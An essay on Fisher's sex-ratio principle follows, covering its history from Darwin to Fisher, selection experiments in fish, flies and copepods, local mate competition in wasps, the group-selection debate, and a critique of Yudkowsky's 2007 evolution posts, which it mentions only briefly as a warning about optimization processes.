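# Fisher's sex-ratio principle and its use as a warning in reasoning about AI

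## Why parents have as many sons as daughters: the argument from 1871 to 1930 and its later tests

Fisher's principle is the standard explanation in evolutionary biology for why most species with separate sexes produce about as many males as females. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, set it out in two pages of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). When one sex is scarce, its members have more offspring on average than members of the other sex. Parents who produce more of the scarce sex therefore have more grandchildren, and if their tendency is heritable, it spreads until neither sex is scarce. A population would often grow faster with fewer males, so biologists, beginning with George Williams in 1966, have used the sex ratio as evidence about whether natural selection works for the good of groups. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of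 advanced AI, used it as a warning against expecting an optimization process to deliver what its observers would like.

One male can father many broods. In a species whose fathers do not help raise the young, a hundred animals can produce 90 broods in a season if ten are male, but only 50 if fifty are male. Douglas Futuyma's textbook therefore calls the even ratio "quite a puzzle" for anyone who expects selection to serve the group, in a passage quoted in *Another case of individual selection trumping group selection* (2013), a post by the biologist Jerry Coyne on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

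The sex ratio is the proportion of offspring that are male, so 1/2 means equal numbers of sons and daughters. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene. An individual's fitness is its expected success in leaving descendants, relative to others in the population. Selection is frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common the trait is.

"Benefit" also has several meanings here. A trait benefits a group if groups in which it is common grow faster, survive longer or send out more migrants than other groups. It benefits an individual if that individual leaves more descendants than other members of the same population. It benefits a gene, or strictly an allele, if that allele's share of the gene pool increases.

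### Darwin's argument from monogamy

People noticed that the sexes are nearly equal in number long before they had a theory of selection. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot tabulated 82 years of London christenings and found more boys than girls in every year. He credited God with supplying the extra boys to make up for the greater mortality of males before marriage. In the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin used selection to explain the near-equality instead. He imagined a species with an excess of males, many of whom never find a mate. Pairs that happen to produce fewer sons and more daughters than others have fewer unmated offspring, and therefore more descendants. Those descendants inherit the tendency, so the excess of males shrinks. An excess of females would shrink in the same way.

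Gardner (2023) points out in *The rarer-sex effect* that Darwin's argument works only if animals pair off one to one. If males take several mates, a surplus of females need not leave any female unmated. Darwin added only that the argument would hold for polygamous species if the excess of females were "inordinately great". In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober takes this to mean that if each male had three mates, selection would bring the share of females down to 75% and stop there. Under monogamy, an even ratio also gives the group the most broods, so Darwin's version doesn't cover cases where the interests of the group and the parent differ.

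Darwin withdrew the argument in the second edition, in 1874, writing that the problem was so intricate that it was "safer to leave its solution for the future". He did not give his reasons. Sober suspects that polygamy was the reason, because Darwin knew of polygamous primates and thought that early humans had probably been polygamous too. Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, think that Darwin may never have fully grasped the principle, since he did not compare the average male with the average female or extend the count to grandchildren.

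### Düsing's count of grandchildren

Karl Düsing, a doctoral student at the University of Jena, took both of those steps in work he published in 1883 and 1884. Suppose a generation of *m* males and *f* females has *N* children. Every child has exactly one father and one mother, so the males together have *N* children, and so do the females. The average male therefore has *N/m* children and the average female has *N/f*. If males are scarcer, *N/m* is larger. The argument no longer depends on monogamy, because the average for males is the same even if some father dozens of young and others none.

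Suppose, for example, that every mother has 3 daughters and 1 son, and that every daughter later has 4 children. There are three females for each male, so the average son has 12 children. An ordinary mother then has 24 grandchildren, 12 through her three daughters and 12 through her son. A mother who has four sons instead has 48. The last column of the table gives the number of grandchildren when sons and daughters are equally common and each daughter still has 4 children.

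| A mother's own brood | Grandchildren when other mothers have 3 daughters and 1 son | Grandchildren when sons and daughters are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 4 daughters | 16 | 16 |
| 3 daughters, 1 son | 24 | 16 |
| 2 daughters, 2 sons | 32 | 16 |
| 1 daughter, 3 sons | 40 | 16 |
| 4 sons | 48 | 16 |

An ordinary mother has 24 grandchildren because every grandchild has two grandmothers and counts once for each. A hundred such mothers have 300 daughters, who bear 1,200 children. That is 12 for each of the hundred, and counting every grandchild twice gives 24.

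By the same arithmetic, having four sons doubles the mother's own share of grandchildren but reduces the population's total. Her sons add nothing to that total, because other males would have fathered those 48 children if her sons had not existed. She has no daughters, so the population ends up with 12 fewer grandchildren than if she had had an ordinary brood. As her sons' descendants spread the tendency to have more sons, the population moves towards two sons and two daughters per mother. At that point, a hundred mothers have 800 grandchildren between them, down from 1,200.

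Selection on the sex ratio stops at equal numbers because every mix of sons and daughters then gives a mother the same expected number of grandchildren. A mother with *k* offspring, of whom *s* are sons, can expect *s* × *N/m* + (*k* − *s*) × *N/f* grandchildren. When *m* equals *f*, this comes to *k* × *N/m*, which does not depend on *s*. Individual mothers need not have equal numbers of sons and daughters. A population in which half the mothers had only sons and the other half only daughters would be just as balanced, but if either kind of mother became more common, the sex she produced would become more abundant and she would expect fewer grandchildren than the other kind. In Düsing's example of an unbalanced population, males are twice as numerous as females, and a mother with three daughters for every son has 7/5 as many grandchildren as a mother with three sons for every daughter, given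 broods of the same size.

### Cobb, Fisher and parental expenditure

Düsing thought that mothers adjusted their broods to whichever sex was scarce among living animals, and like Darwin he mistakenly thought that the balance among adults was what mattered. If half of all males die after leaving their parents but before breeding, each survivor has twice as many children as he would otherwise have had, so the average number of children per son who left home is unchanged. A mother therefore gains nothing by producing extra sons to make up for such deaths. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini recognized in 1908 that the effect of these deaths cancels out, but a logical error then led him to reject the whole principle.

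John Austin Cobb, an English solicitor with no academic post, put the argument into nearly its modern form in a 1914 paper in *The Eugenics Review*. Cobb made Gini's point about deaths and then considered what parents spend on their children. A boy who dies in infancy needs no more food, so his parents can spend the saving on his brothers and sisters. Since more boys than girls die young, parents spend less on the average boy, and Cobb proposed this as the reason human births include slightly more boys than girls.

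He also saw that counting grandchildren can mislead when the sexes breed at different ages. If men in a growing population marry younger women, a son can expect more children than a daughter can, but his children are born later and each makes up a smaller share of a larger generation, so the two effects cancel. The quantity that matters is now called reproductive value, the expected share that an individual or class of individuals contributes to the ancestry of distant generations.

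Fisher named reproductive value and set out its mathematics in 1927 and again in his 1930 book. His sex-ratio argument starts at the moment when parents stop spending on their young. The males of a generation then have the same total reproductive value as the females, because "each sex must supply half the ancestry of all future generations". If parents as a whole spent less on sons than on daughters, the same expenditure would yield more reproductive value through sons, and parents inclined to have sons would leave more descendants. Selection would raise the proportion of sons until total expenditure on each sex was equal. Fisher's general principle is therefore one of equal expenditure, and equal numbers follow only when a son and a daughter require the same expenditure.

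Sober's derivation makes this easy to check. Suppose raising a son takes *c*<sub>m</sub> units of resources and raising a daughter takes *c*<sub>f</sub>, and let *m* and *f* now count the males and females who reach independence. One unit spent on sons brings a mother *N*/(*m* × *c*<sub>m</sub>) grandchildren, and one unit spent on daughters brings *N*/(*f* × *c*<sub>f</sub>). The two returns are equal when *m* × *c*<sub>m</sub> = *f* × *c*<sub>f</sub>, that is, when the generation spends as much in total on sons as on daughters.

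Seger and Stubblefield give a numerical example. Suppose that a daughter takes twice the resources to raise that a son does, and that a mother has enough for 12 sons or 6 daughters. If the population had equal numbers of each sex, a typical brood would be 4 sons and 4 daughters. A mother who had only sons would have 12 offspring instead of 8, and each would have as many children on average as any other offspring, so her tendency to have sons would spread. The advantage disappears when the typical brood is 6 sons and 3 daughters. The population then has two sons for every daughter, so a son has half as many children on average as a daughter, but he also takes half the resources to raise.

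Credit for the argument is disputed. Fisher cited neither Düsing nor Cobb for it, and he knew Darwin's treatment from the second edition, where only the retraction survives. Gardner calls the traditional attribution to Fisher incorrect and regards the 1930 passage as essentially Cobb's argument with one change. For a long time, the evidence that Fisher had seen Cobb's paper was circumstantial. The paper appeared in the same journal issue as two book reviews by Fisher. Gardner (2023) showed in *R. A. Fisher on J. A. Cobb's The problem of the sex-ratio* that Fisher had cited the paper elsewhere in 1930, which makes loose citation habits a likelier explanation for the missing citation than concealment. Sober stresses how far the successive versions differ in their predictions. Düsing expected equal numbers at breeding age, and Fisher expected equal parental expenditure on the two sexes up to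 independence. It seems fair to say that the advantage of the rarer sex was common knowledge by 1914 and that the claim of equal expenditure was Fisher's own.

That claim is also the part that does not hold in general. As Gardner explains, it assumes that when parents spend equally on the two sexes, a little more spent on sons would bring the same return as a little more spent on daughters. But extra food might do almost nothing for a son's chances of mating while making a daughter noticeably more fertile. In Gardner's formula, the reproductive success of sons rises as spending to the power *a*, and that of daughters as spending to the power *b*. If both sexes inherit equally from both parents, the unbeatable strategy is to spend a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) on sons. A strategy is unbeatable if no rare alternative can outdo it once the whole population follows it. The share is one half when *a*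 = *b*, as Fisher said, but one third when *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1. Gardner thinks such complications are likelier in birds and mammals, which give a lot of care to a few young, than in insects that scatter many similar eggs.

*A demographic model for sex ratio evolution* (Shyu and Caswell, 2016) also qualifies the point about later deaths. Its model has separate juvenile and adult stages, and the chance of finding a mate depends on how many adults of each sex there are. In that model, deaths after the end of parental care can shift the sex ratio at birth, contrary to the usual conclusion. The rarer sex still has the advantage, but the cancellation is exact only in simpler models. The basic argument also assumes random mating across a large population, and William Hamilton explored in 1967 what happens when mating is not random in this way.

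### Selection experiments

The even sex ratio of humans and most other mammals is weaker evidence for Fisher's principle than it looks. A male with an X and a Y chromosome puts each into half of his sperm, so half of his offspring will be sons whether or not selection acts on the ratio. Such species also have very little heritable variation in the sex ratio. According to Tai (2014), in *The extraordinary sex ratios in the splash pool copepod Tigriopus californicus*, most attempts to test the principle in them have failed for this reason. Experimenters have had to use animals with less regular ways of determining sex, push a population away from an even ratio, and see whether it returns.

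Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, studied the Atlantic silverside, a small fish whose sex depends on both its genes and the temperature at which it develops. They kept five populations at constant temperatures for five to six years. These artificial conditions at first skewed the sex ratio heavily, but over later generations the proportion of the minority sex rose until the ratio was balanced.

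Alexandra Basolo's 1994 experiment used the southern platyfish, which has three sex chromosomes where most species have two. XX, WX and WY fish are female, while XY and YY fish are male. Most pairings give half sons, but a WX female and an XY male average one son in four offspring, and an XX female and a YY male have only sons. An experimenter can therefore set a population's starting point by choosing its founders. Basolo (2001) reports in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability* that populations that began away from the equilibrium moved towards a sex ratio of 1/2 along the paths computer simulations had predicted.

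Basolo's 2001 experiment started two tanks of 104 fish each at a predicted equilibrium. After 28 weeks, the proportion of XX females had risen from 4% to 14% in both tanks, apparently because these females mature early. Yet the sex ratios were 0.47 and 0.49, not significantly different from 1/2. Many different mixtures of the three chromosomes produce a balanced population, and both populations had shifted from one such mixture to another.

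The fullest test of Fisher's principle used *Drosophila mediopunctata*, a fruit fly in which some males carry an X chromosome that gets into far more than half of their working sperm, so they father mostly daughters. Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues (1998), in *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, used this trait to create populations with a large excess of females. Alleles on the other chromosomes that shifted reproduction back towards sons then became more common, and the share of males rose from 16% to 32% in 49 generations. The researchers calculated that the populations would need 330 generations, or 29 years, to reach 49%.

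They describe their experiment as the first to meet all of Fisher's assumptions, and Tai agrees. Basolo objects that neither the silverside study nor the fly study checked that sons and daughters require the same parental expenditure. If they don't, equal numbers may not mean equal total expenditure. Her own laboratory tests on platyfish had found no difference. The objection is correct, though it probably matters less for animals that lay many similar eggs and leave them than for mammals.

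The theory explains why the flies moved toward an equal sex ratio so slowly. If a parent devotes a share *x* of its resources to sons, in a population where the average share is *X*, its fitness relative to the average is ½ × [*x/X* + (1 − *x*)/(1 − *X*)], a formula that Seger and Stubblefield adapt from a 1953 paper by Shaw and Mohler. When *X* is 0.45, a parent who divides its resources equally does 1% better than average. When *X* is 0.49, the same parent does only 0.04% better. Selection weakens as the population nears balance, so the last part of the return takes by far the longest. Carvalho and colleagues warn that in reptiles whose sex depends on nest temperature, selection might therefore correct a skewed ratio too slowly to save a threatened species.

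Tai's own experiment suggests that the speed varies a great deal even within one species. Tai studied a tiny crustacean that lives in splash pools on the Pacific coast. It has no sex chromosomes, and its sex seems to depend on both many genes and its surroundings. Tai took lines that had been bred for an excess of males or of females, stopped the selective breeding, and followed them for up to 17 generations. The lines represented eight combinations of origin, direction of bias and breeding regime. In seven of these, the sex ratio moved towards 1/2, and the estimated time to come within five percentage points of it ranged from 5 to 108 generations. In the eighth, the ratio did not move. Unselected control lines from San Diego also stayed mostly female-biased, which one would not expect from Fisher's argument. Tai suggests that the complicated way sex is determined in these animals and the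 instability of their pools may be responsible.

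## Group, individual or gene: the dispute over the sex ratio since 1966

### Williams's test

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American evolutionary biologist George Williams used the sex ratio to test group selection, the process that would spread traits because they benefit groups. As Sober recounts the argument, if group selection had shaped sex ratios, mothers should adjust their broods to the state of the population. They should have mostly daughters when there is room to grow, because that maximizes the group's output of young, and mostly sons when the population is about to exhaust its food, to slow its growth. Competition among individuals in a large, freely mating population should instead lead to equal expenditure on the two sexes, whatever the population needs.

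Williams reported that humans, fruit flies, farm animals and all other well-studied species had sex ratios close to even, and he took this as strong evidence against group selection. Sober replies that this claim was wrong even by what biologists knew in 1966, because many insects have a large excess of females. Williams's examples were also weak, because their sex chromosomes alone would keep the ratio nearly even. An even ratio can at most show that group selection was too weak to change the outcome, not that it was absent.

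In 1967 William Hamilton gave a better reason for doubting that group benefit could control the sex ratio. If some groups evolved an excess of females, a male arriving from another group would find many mates and leave many descendants. They would inherit whatever tendency to produce sons had led to his birth, so even occasional mating between groups should destroy the excess.

### Genes that gain from a skewed ratio

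An even sex ratio is evidence against selection for the benefit of the group, but it doesn't show whether selection works for the individual or for the gene. Most of a mother's genes are as likely to pass to a son as to a daughter, so a mother with more grandchildren than average also passes on more copies of those genes than average. The individual and gene views therefore both predict a ratio of 1/2.

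The two views differ on genes that only one sex passes on. A Y chromosome goes from father to son, so a father's daughters don't spread it. Hamilton imagined a Y chromosome with a mutation that made sperm carrying it always fertilize the egg before other sperm could. Such a chromosome is an extreme case of a segregation distorter, a genetic element that gets into more than the usual half of a carrier's eggs or sperm. Its carriers father only sons, twice as many as ordinary males do, so the ratio of carriers to ordinary males doubles every generation.

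Hamilton simulated a population that started with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, one of whom carried the mutation. Mating was random and each female had two offspring, so the population would have stayed the same size without the mutation. By the tenth generation, carriers outnumbered ordinary males and the number of females had fallen to about 410. In the fifteenth generation, the expected number of females fell below one and the population died out.

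The mutation is also bad for its carriers, who end up with fewer grandchildren. Once there are three males for every female, a carrier can expect half as many grandchildren as a male whose offspring are half daughters. His Y chromosome spreads anyway, because all his sons inherit it and pass it on to all their offspring.

An X chromosome with the same advantage in sperm makes its carriers father only daughters. In Hamilton's simulation, it spread about a third as fast as the mutant Y, and at first it made the population grow at an accelerating rate. By generation 27, there were too few males to fertilize all the females, but the X kept spreading, and this population eventually died out too.

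Fisher's principle still applies to the other chromosomes. An allele there that blocks a distorter leads to more offspring of the scarcer sex and so gains an advantage. This happened in the fruit flies that Carvalho and colleagues studied. Hamilton thought such blocking might explain why so much of the Y chromosome is inactive in many species.

Some genes, the best known being those in mitochondria, are inherited only from the mother. Sons normally don't pass these genes on, so selection on the genes favors producing daughters. Cosmides and Tooby (1981), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, divided the genome into sets of genes that benefit from the same outcomes, and observed that no single sex ratio is best for every set. Formulas in Frank (1986), *Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios*, show that in a large population with random mating, selection on ordinary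 genes favors a sex ratio (the proportion of males) of 1/2, selection on the Y chromosome favors 1, and selection on maternally inherited genes favors 0.

Some biologists had argued that the rest of the genome would always neutralize a minority of genes with opposed interests. Egbert Leigh called this the "parliament of the genes". Cosmides and Tooby reply that nothing guarantees this, and point to plants in which maternally inherited genes make the pollen sterile. These cases seem to me the clearest evidence for gene-level selection that the sex ratio offers, because counting grandchildren gives the wrong answer in all of them.

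### Local mate competition

Hamilton also considered what happens when ordinary genes control the sex ratio but mating is not random. Suppose *n* mated female wasps lay equal numbers of eggs on the same host, such as a fly pupa. Their offspring mate only with one another, and the mated daughters then fly off to find new hosts. Brothers often compete for the same females, which Hamilton called local mate competition.

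Suppose that every mother has a sex ratio of *r*, and one of them replaces a daughter with a son. The group contains (1 − *r*)/*r* females for each male, so the extra son can expect that many mates. But he takes a share 1/*n* of them from his own brothers, so his mother's net gain is only (1 − 1/*n*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*. She has also lost more than one daughter's worth of reproduction. With probability 1/*n*, that daughter would have mated with one of her sons, so the loss is 1 + 1/*n*. The exchange makes no difference when

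(1 − 1/*n*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* = 1 + 1/*n*,

and solving for *r* gives the unbeatable sex ratio, (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

With two mothers per host, the unbeatable ratio is 1/4. With three it is 1/3, with ten it is 0.45, and it approaches Fisher's 1/2 as the number grows. With one mother, the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, confirmed the formula with a more exact genetic argument. They also explained why Hamilton's simulation of wasps, whose males develop from unfertilized eggs, had put the unbeatable ratio for two mothers between 0.205 and 0.215 instead of at 1/4. Inbreeding makes a mother wasp more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, and the corrected formula gives 3/14, or 0.214.

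The whole dispute depends on the case of two mothers. Suppose each mother has 12 offspring, usually 6 sons and 6 daughters. A mother's score is the number of her mated daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If both mothers in a group have the usual brood, each scores 6 + 6 = 12.

Now suppose one mother has 3 sons and 9 daughters. Her group contains 9 males and 15 females, so each male has 5/3 mates on average. She scores 9 + 5 = 14 and her group-mate scores 6 + 10 = 16. Relative to an average mother elsewhere, she scores 1.17 and her group-mate 1.33. Her score is lower than her group-mate's but higher than the population average, so her tendency to have daughters spreads.

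| A mother's own brood | Her score when her group-mate has 6 sons and 6 daughters | Her score when her group-mate has 3 sons and 9 daughters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 sons, 6 daughters | 12 | 16 |
| 3 sons, 9 daughters | 14 | 18 |

If the few males could fertilize every female, the group would do best when both mothers had almost no sons, and each mother would score close to 24. Hamilton was pleased to find that the actual solution, a ratio of 1/4 with a score of 18, lies exactly halfway between that outcome and the even ratio.

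### Evidence from wasps and beetles

*Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, lives much as Hamilton's model assumes. According to *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, the males are flightless and compete for mates where they emerge, while the females usually mate once and then leave. In experiments H. G. Wylie published in 1966, the sex ratio was 0.20 in the control group and 0.59 when females encountered other females on a host that already contained eggs. Wylie moved eggs to prevent overcrowding, so the deaths of female larvae could not explain the change.

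The ratio shifted in the direction Hamilton's formula predicts, but much too far. The formula gives 1/4 for two mothers and never more than 1/2. This may be because the formula assumes broods of equal size. If a second female adds only a few eggs to a host where four-fifths of the offspring are female, each of her sons will have nearly four mates on average, so she does best by producing mostly sons.

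Fritz Van Emden examined 108 broods from mated mothers of another wasp, *Cephalonomia quadridentata*. Of these, 59 contained exactly one male, as expected if brothers usually mate with their sisters. But 30 broods had no males and nine had no females, which suggests that some of the wasps mate outside their brood.

Bark beetles allow a fairer version of Williams's test than mammals do, because related species differ in how they mate. F. G. Browne found 21 males among 196 beetles of *Poecilips gedeanus*, which mates before leaving the host it grew up in. He found 26 males among 58 in *Carposinus perakensis*, which mates after dispersing. In a third group of species, males also disperse before mating, and a successful male attracts up to eight females. Many males die unmated, and the population could apparently manage with far fewer of them, yet the sex ratio is about 1/2. Having several mates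 per male does not skew the ratio unless relatives also mate with each other.

*Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that later research has found the predicted changes in species as different as fig wasps and malaria parasites. According to the review *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, many studies support the theory, but some of the examples are unconvincing.

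Wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus* are a clear exception to the simple formula, because they have very few sons even when many mothers share a host. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, suggest that a few dominant mothers produce most of the sons and suppress those of the others. Kinship may also matter, since sex ratios in the family that includes *Sclerodermus* depend on both how many mothers share a host and whether they are sisters. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, extended the theory to cover this, and their predictions agree with the direction of the results.

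### Two explanations of the female bias

In 1981 Robert Colwell, partly in joint work with David Sloan Wilson, argued that female-biased sex ratios are evidence of group selection. When the two kinds of mother in the table share a host, the one with the even brood always does better, by 16 to 14. When both mothers are of the same kind, selection within the group has nothing to act on. The female-biased brood can therefore spread only because groups differ in how many mated daughters they send out. A group with two even-brood mothers sends out 12, a mixed group 15, and a group with two female-biased mothers 18.

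Without differences between groups, the bias disappears. If every host had exactly one mother of each kind, brothers would still compete and siblings would still mate, but every group would send out 15 daughters and the even brood would take over. Taylor and Bulmer's equations give a similar result for a single isolated group, where the equilibrium is 1/2 however inbred the group becomes. Williams himself had said that group selection should produce an excess of females in a growing population, and according to Sober, he accepted in 1992 that Hamilton's model could be read this way.

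Leonard Nunney (1985) and others explained the same bias by individual selection. I think their best argument is that the female-biased mother gives nothing up. In the table, she scores two points more than she would with an even brood, whichever kind of group-mate she has. Her group-mate may gain even more, but that does her no harm, because selection depends on her share of the whole next generation, not her rank on one fly pupa. Her gain can also be explained simply within her own family, since her sons compete less with one another and have more females to mate with.

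Frank answers an apparent problem for this view, Colwell and Wilson's case of one mother of each kind on every host. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are than random members of the population. Since each mother in this case shares a host with a mother of the opposite kind, her relatedness to that group-mate is −1. Her relatedness to herself is 1, so the average is zero, and the relatedness formula also gives a sex ratio of 1/2.

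The two explanations also agree on the speed of change. Suppose that half of all mothers are of each kind and that they settle on hosts at random. Suppose also that the tendency passes equally through sons and daughters, so that each new mother has the kind of brood that either her own mother or her mate's mother had, with equal probability. Female-biased mothers then score 16 on average and even-brood mothers score 14, so the female-biased share rises from 50% to 53.3% in one generation. An equation that George Price published in 1970 divides this change into two parts:

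*w̄* Δ*q* = Cov(*w*<sub>d</sub>, *q*<sub>d</sub>) + E(*w*<sub>d</sub> Δ*q*<sub>d</sub>)

Here *q* is the share of female-biased mothers in the population and *w̄* is the population's average score, while *q*<sub>d</sub> and *w*<sub>d</sub> are the same quantities for group *d*. The first term on the right measures selection between groups, which adds 5.0 percentage points, and the second measures selection within groups, which subtracts 1.7. The total is 3.3 points, the same as before.

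Frank used Price's equation to show that, for ordinary genes under local mate competition, the unbeatable sex ratio is (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the average relatedness between a mother and the broods in her group. With *n* unrelated mothers, *ρ* is 1/*n*, which gives Hamilton's formula. If two mothers who share a host are related by one half, *ρ* is 3/4 and the ratio is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for two unrelated mothers. Frank concluded that genetic differences between groups and relatedness within them are "related descriptions for the same phenomenon", though he often found relatedness more useful for describing causes. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* likewise starts from one expression for a mother's fitness and analyzes it in terms of individual, kin and group selection.

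Both approaches therefore predict that the bias toward daughters shrinks as more unrelated mothers share a host and grows when the mothers are relatives. They also predict an excess of sons when sons disperse but daughters stay and compete for a fixed supply of food or nest sites. In that case, with two mothers per group, the expected proportion of sons is 2/3.

I don't know of any observation of sex ratios that would favor one approach over the other if both start from the same facts about mating and kinship. Some empirical questions are still open, such as which *Sclerodermus* mothers produce the sons, but either approach is compatible with any answer.

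The recent dispute is mostly about what to call an adaptation. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), Sober and Wilson agree with their opponents Andy Gardner, Alan Grafen and Stuart West that group selection occurs and that the two kinds of calculation are equivalent. The opponents' calculations use inclusive fitness, which measures an individual's success in passing on genes, including through its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Gardner and Grafen say that the results of selection are always adaptations of individuals, however strong group selection was, because selection leads individuals to maximize inclusive fitness.

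Sober and Wilson object that this makes "individual adaptation" apply to everything. If the members of each group were alike, there would be no selection between individuals in the same group, yet the result would still be an individual adaptation on this definition. They prefer a principle they find in Williams, that an adaptation at some level requires selection at that level. Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, still defends this principle and adds that selection at lower levels tends to undermine such adaptations. The wasps' ratio of 1/4 is a compromise between selection at two levels. The principle doesn't settle how to classify it, and Sober and Wilson leave open what to call such compromises.

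The question of which level selection acts on remains even from the gene's point of view. *The Dynamics of Sex Ratio Evolution* (Argasinski 2013) presents a model in which the success of a sex-ratio gene depends on the proportion of males among all its current carriers, not directly on the sex ratio it causes mothers to produce. Males carry the gene without expressing it, and their mates' behavior affects how many sons and daughters inherit it. Argasinski therefore describes the process as selection at two levels.

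Biologists still use the even ratio as Williams did. Coyne's 2013 post on Why Evolution Is True, for example, presents it as a case of individual selection outweighing group selection. I think this is right for large populations in which unrelated animals mate, and the bark beetles with several mates per male are better evidence for it than humans or farm animals. But under the definition of group selection that Price's equation provides, which Gardner and Grafen also use, group selection is part of the reason some wasps have so few sons.

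## Yudkowsky's posts on evolution, 2007 and 2008

In November 2007 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about evolution on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. In two of them he argues against the idea that selection works for the good of the group. He makes the sex-ratio argument in *Evolving to Extinction*. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, published slightly earlier, he makes a related case using predators that supposedly limit their own breeding and an experiment on beetles. The main text of that post doesn't mention sex ratios. Both posts are now on the website Read the Sequences.

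### The sex-ratio argument

Yudkowsky starts with two groups on opposite sides of a mountain. In group A, every mother has two sons and two daughters, and in group B, one son and three daughters. Both groups have the same number of children, but B has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. These figures are right. If every daughter has four children and each descendant counts once, group A has 8 grandchildren and 16 great-grandchildren per mother, and group B has 12 and 36.

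He then argues that if everyone else has one son for every ten daughters, an individual mother can make "a genetic killing" by having only sons, because the average male has ten times as many children as the average female. That is also correct, but her gain is less than tenfold because ordinary mothers have some sons too. Suppose every brood has 11 offspring, so a daughter has 11 children and a son has 110. An ordinary mother has 220 grandchildren, 110 through her ten daughters and 110 through her son. A mother of 11 sons has 1,210, which is 5.5 times as many.

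Yudkowsky notes that hospitals deliver about as many boys as girls, and concludes that individual selection is overwhelmingly stronger than group selection in humans. He adds that equal numbers fit Fisher's theory only if raising boys and girls took similar resources in hunter-gatherer societies, which he thinks likely.

The sex ratio in a maternity ward can't establish that much. It has the same weakness as Williams's examples, since the sex chromosomes alone would keep the ratio near one half. A human group would also gain relatively little from extra daughters, because Group B's advantage depends on mothers raising just as many children when there is one man for every three women, and Yudkowsky remarks on how much human fathers contribute.

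Even without these problems, moderate group selection would be hard to detect in human births. By Frank's formula for the unbeatable sex ratio, (1 − *ρ*)/2, an average relatedness of 0.05 within mating groups would lower the expected proportion of sons only from 0.5 to 0.475. A population with no group selection would reach the same ratio if sons took about 10% more resources to raise than daughters. And a result for the sex ratio would not carry over to other traits, such as willingness to fight for one's group, because the harm to the individual and the benefit to the group differ from trait to trait.

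Yudkowsky ends with a thought experiment in which a species starts with the mix of sexes that best protects it from extinction. He argues that evolution would "rapidly degrade" that mix to equal expenditure. Selection would push in that direction in a large population with random mating and heritable variation in the sex ratio, but the slow return of Carvalho and colleagues' fruit flies suggests that only the early part of the change would be rapid. In wasps that mate in small groups, selection would stop well short of equal numbers.

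### The mouse gene

After contrasting the individual with the group, Yudkowsky says that the lasting competition is among alleles for their share of the gene pool, and he describes ways an allele's success could destroy a species. He imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carriers die to save everyone else. Non-carriers benefit just as much and survive, so the gene becomes rarer with each rescue until nobody is left to carry out the next one. In another example, a gene for perfect DNA copying spreads because most mutations are harmful, and the species later dies out in an ice age because it can no longer adapt.

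His main real-world example is a segregation distorter that he places on the male sex chromosome of some mice. Carriers father only sons, all of whom inherit it. The reasoning is sound and matches Hamilton's simulation of a mutant Y chromosome, but biologists know of no mouse gene that does this. The famous distorter in mice is the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17, which is not a sex chromosome. A male with one copy typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, daughters as well as sons, so it doesn't skew the sex ratio. Mice with two copies usually die before birth, and the males that survive are sterile.

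Yudkowsky adds that if mice could fly and migrate, they would probably merge into one breeding population and the distorter would drive them extinct. A *t* haplotype that is fatal in two copies would not do that. Suppose that carrier males pass it to a share *k* of their offspring and carrier females pass it to half. In a large population with random mating, the share of adults carrying it then settles at

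1 − √(1/*k* − 1).

When *k* is 0.9, two-thirds of adults are carriers and a fifth of all embryos die. These deaths stop the gene from spreading further, because embryos with two copies become more frequent as the gene becomes more common.

Wild mice carry the *t* haplotype much less often than this. In the early 1960s the geneticist Richard Lewontin suggested that group selection was the reason, because small groups die out when the gene takes over and all their males are sterile. Williams accepted this in 1966 as a convincing case of group selection, and a UC Santa Cruz course outline still lists it under that heading. Yudkowsky mentions a similar speculation about his mouse gene, so he probably merged Lewontin's real case with Hamilton's imaginary one.

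Mosquitoes would have been a better example for Yudkowsky. In *Aedes aegypti* and *Culex pipiens*, some males carry a distorter that damages the chromosome that would have produced daughters, so they father mostly sons. Both species have survived, partly because many mosquitoes have versions of that chromosome that resist the damage. Resistance spreads when females are scarce, as one would expect from Fisher's principle.

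### Predators and the cost of restraint

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky discusses biologists such as Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, who before 1966 believed that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. He uses foxes and rabbits as an illustration. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare are available to every fox nearby, including the cubs of foxes that did not hold back. Restraint can spread only if its benefits go disproportionately to other restrained foxes. Yudkowsky gives the condition as

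*C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>,

where *C* is what restraint costs the fox, *B* is what it gives to others, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between a fox and the neighbors who benefit.

He then cites a computer simulation of altruists, who give up some fitness to help their group, and selfish individuals, who don't. In the basic version, altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, a group of pure altruists is twice as fit as a purely selfish group, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the individuals that die. Both types persist. The altruists lose if the group size or the fitness loss doubles, or if the benefit halves.

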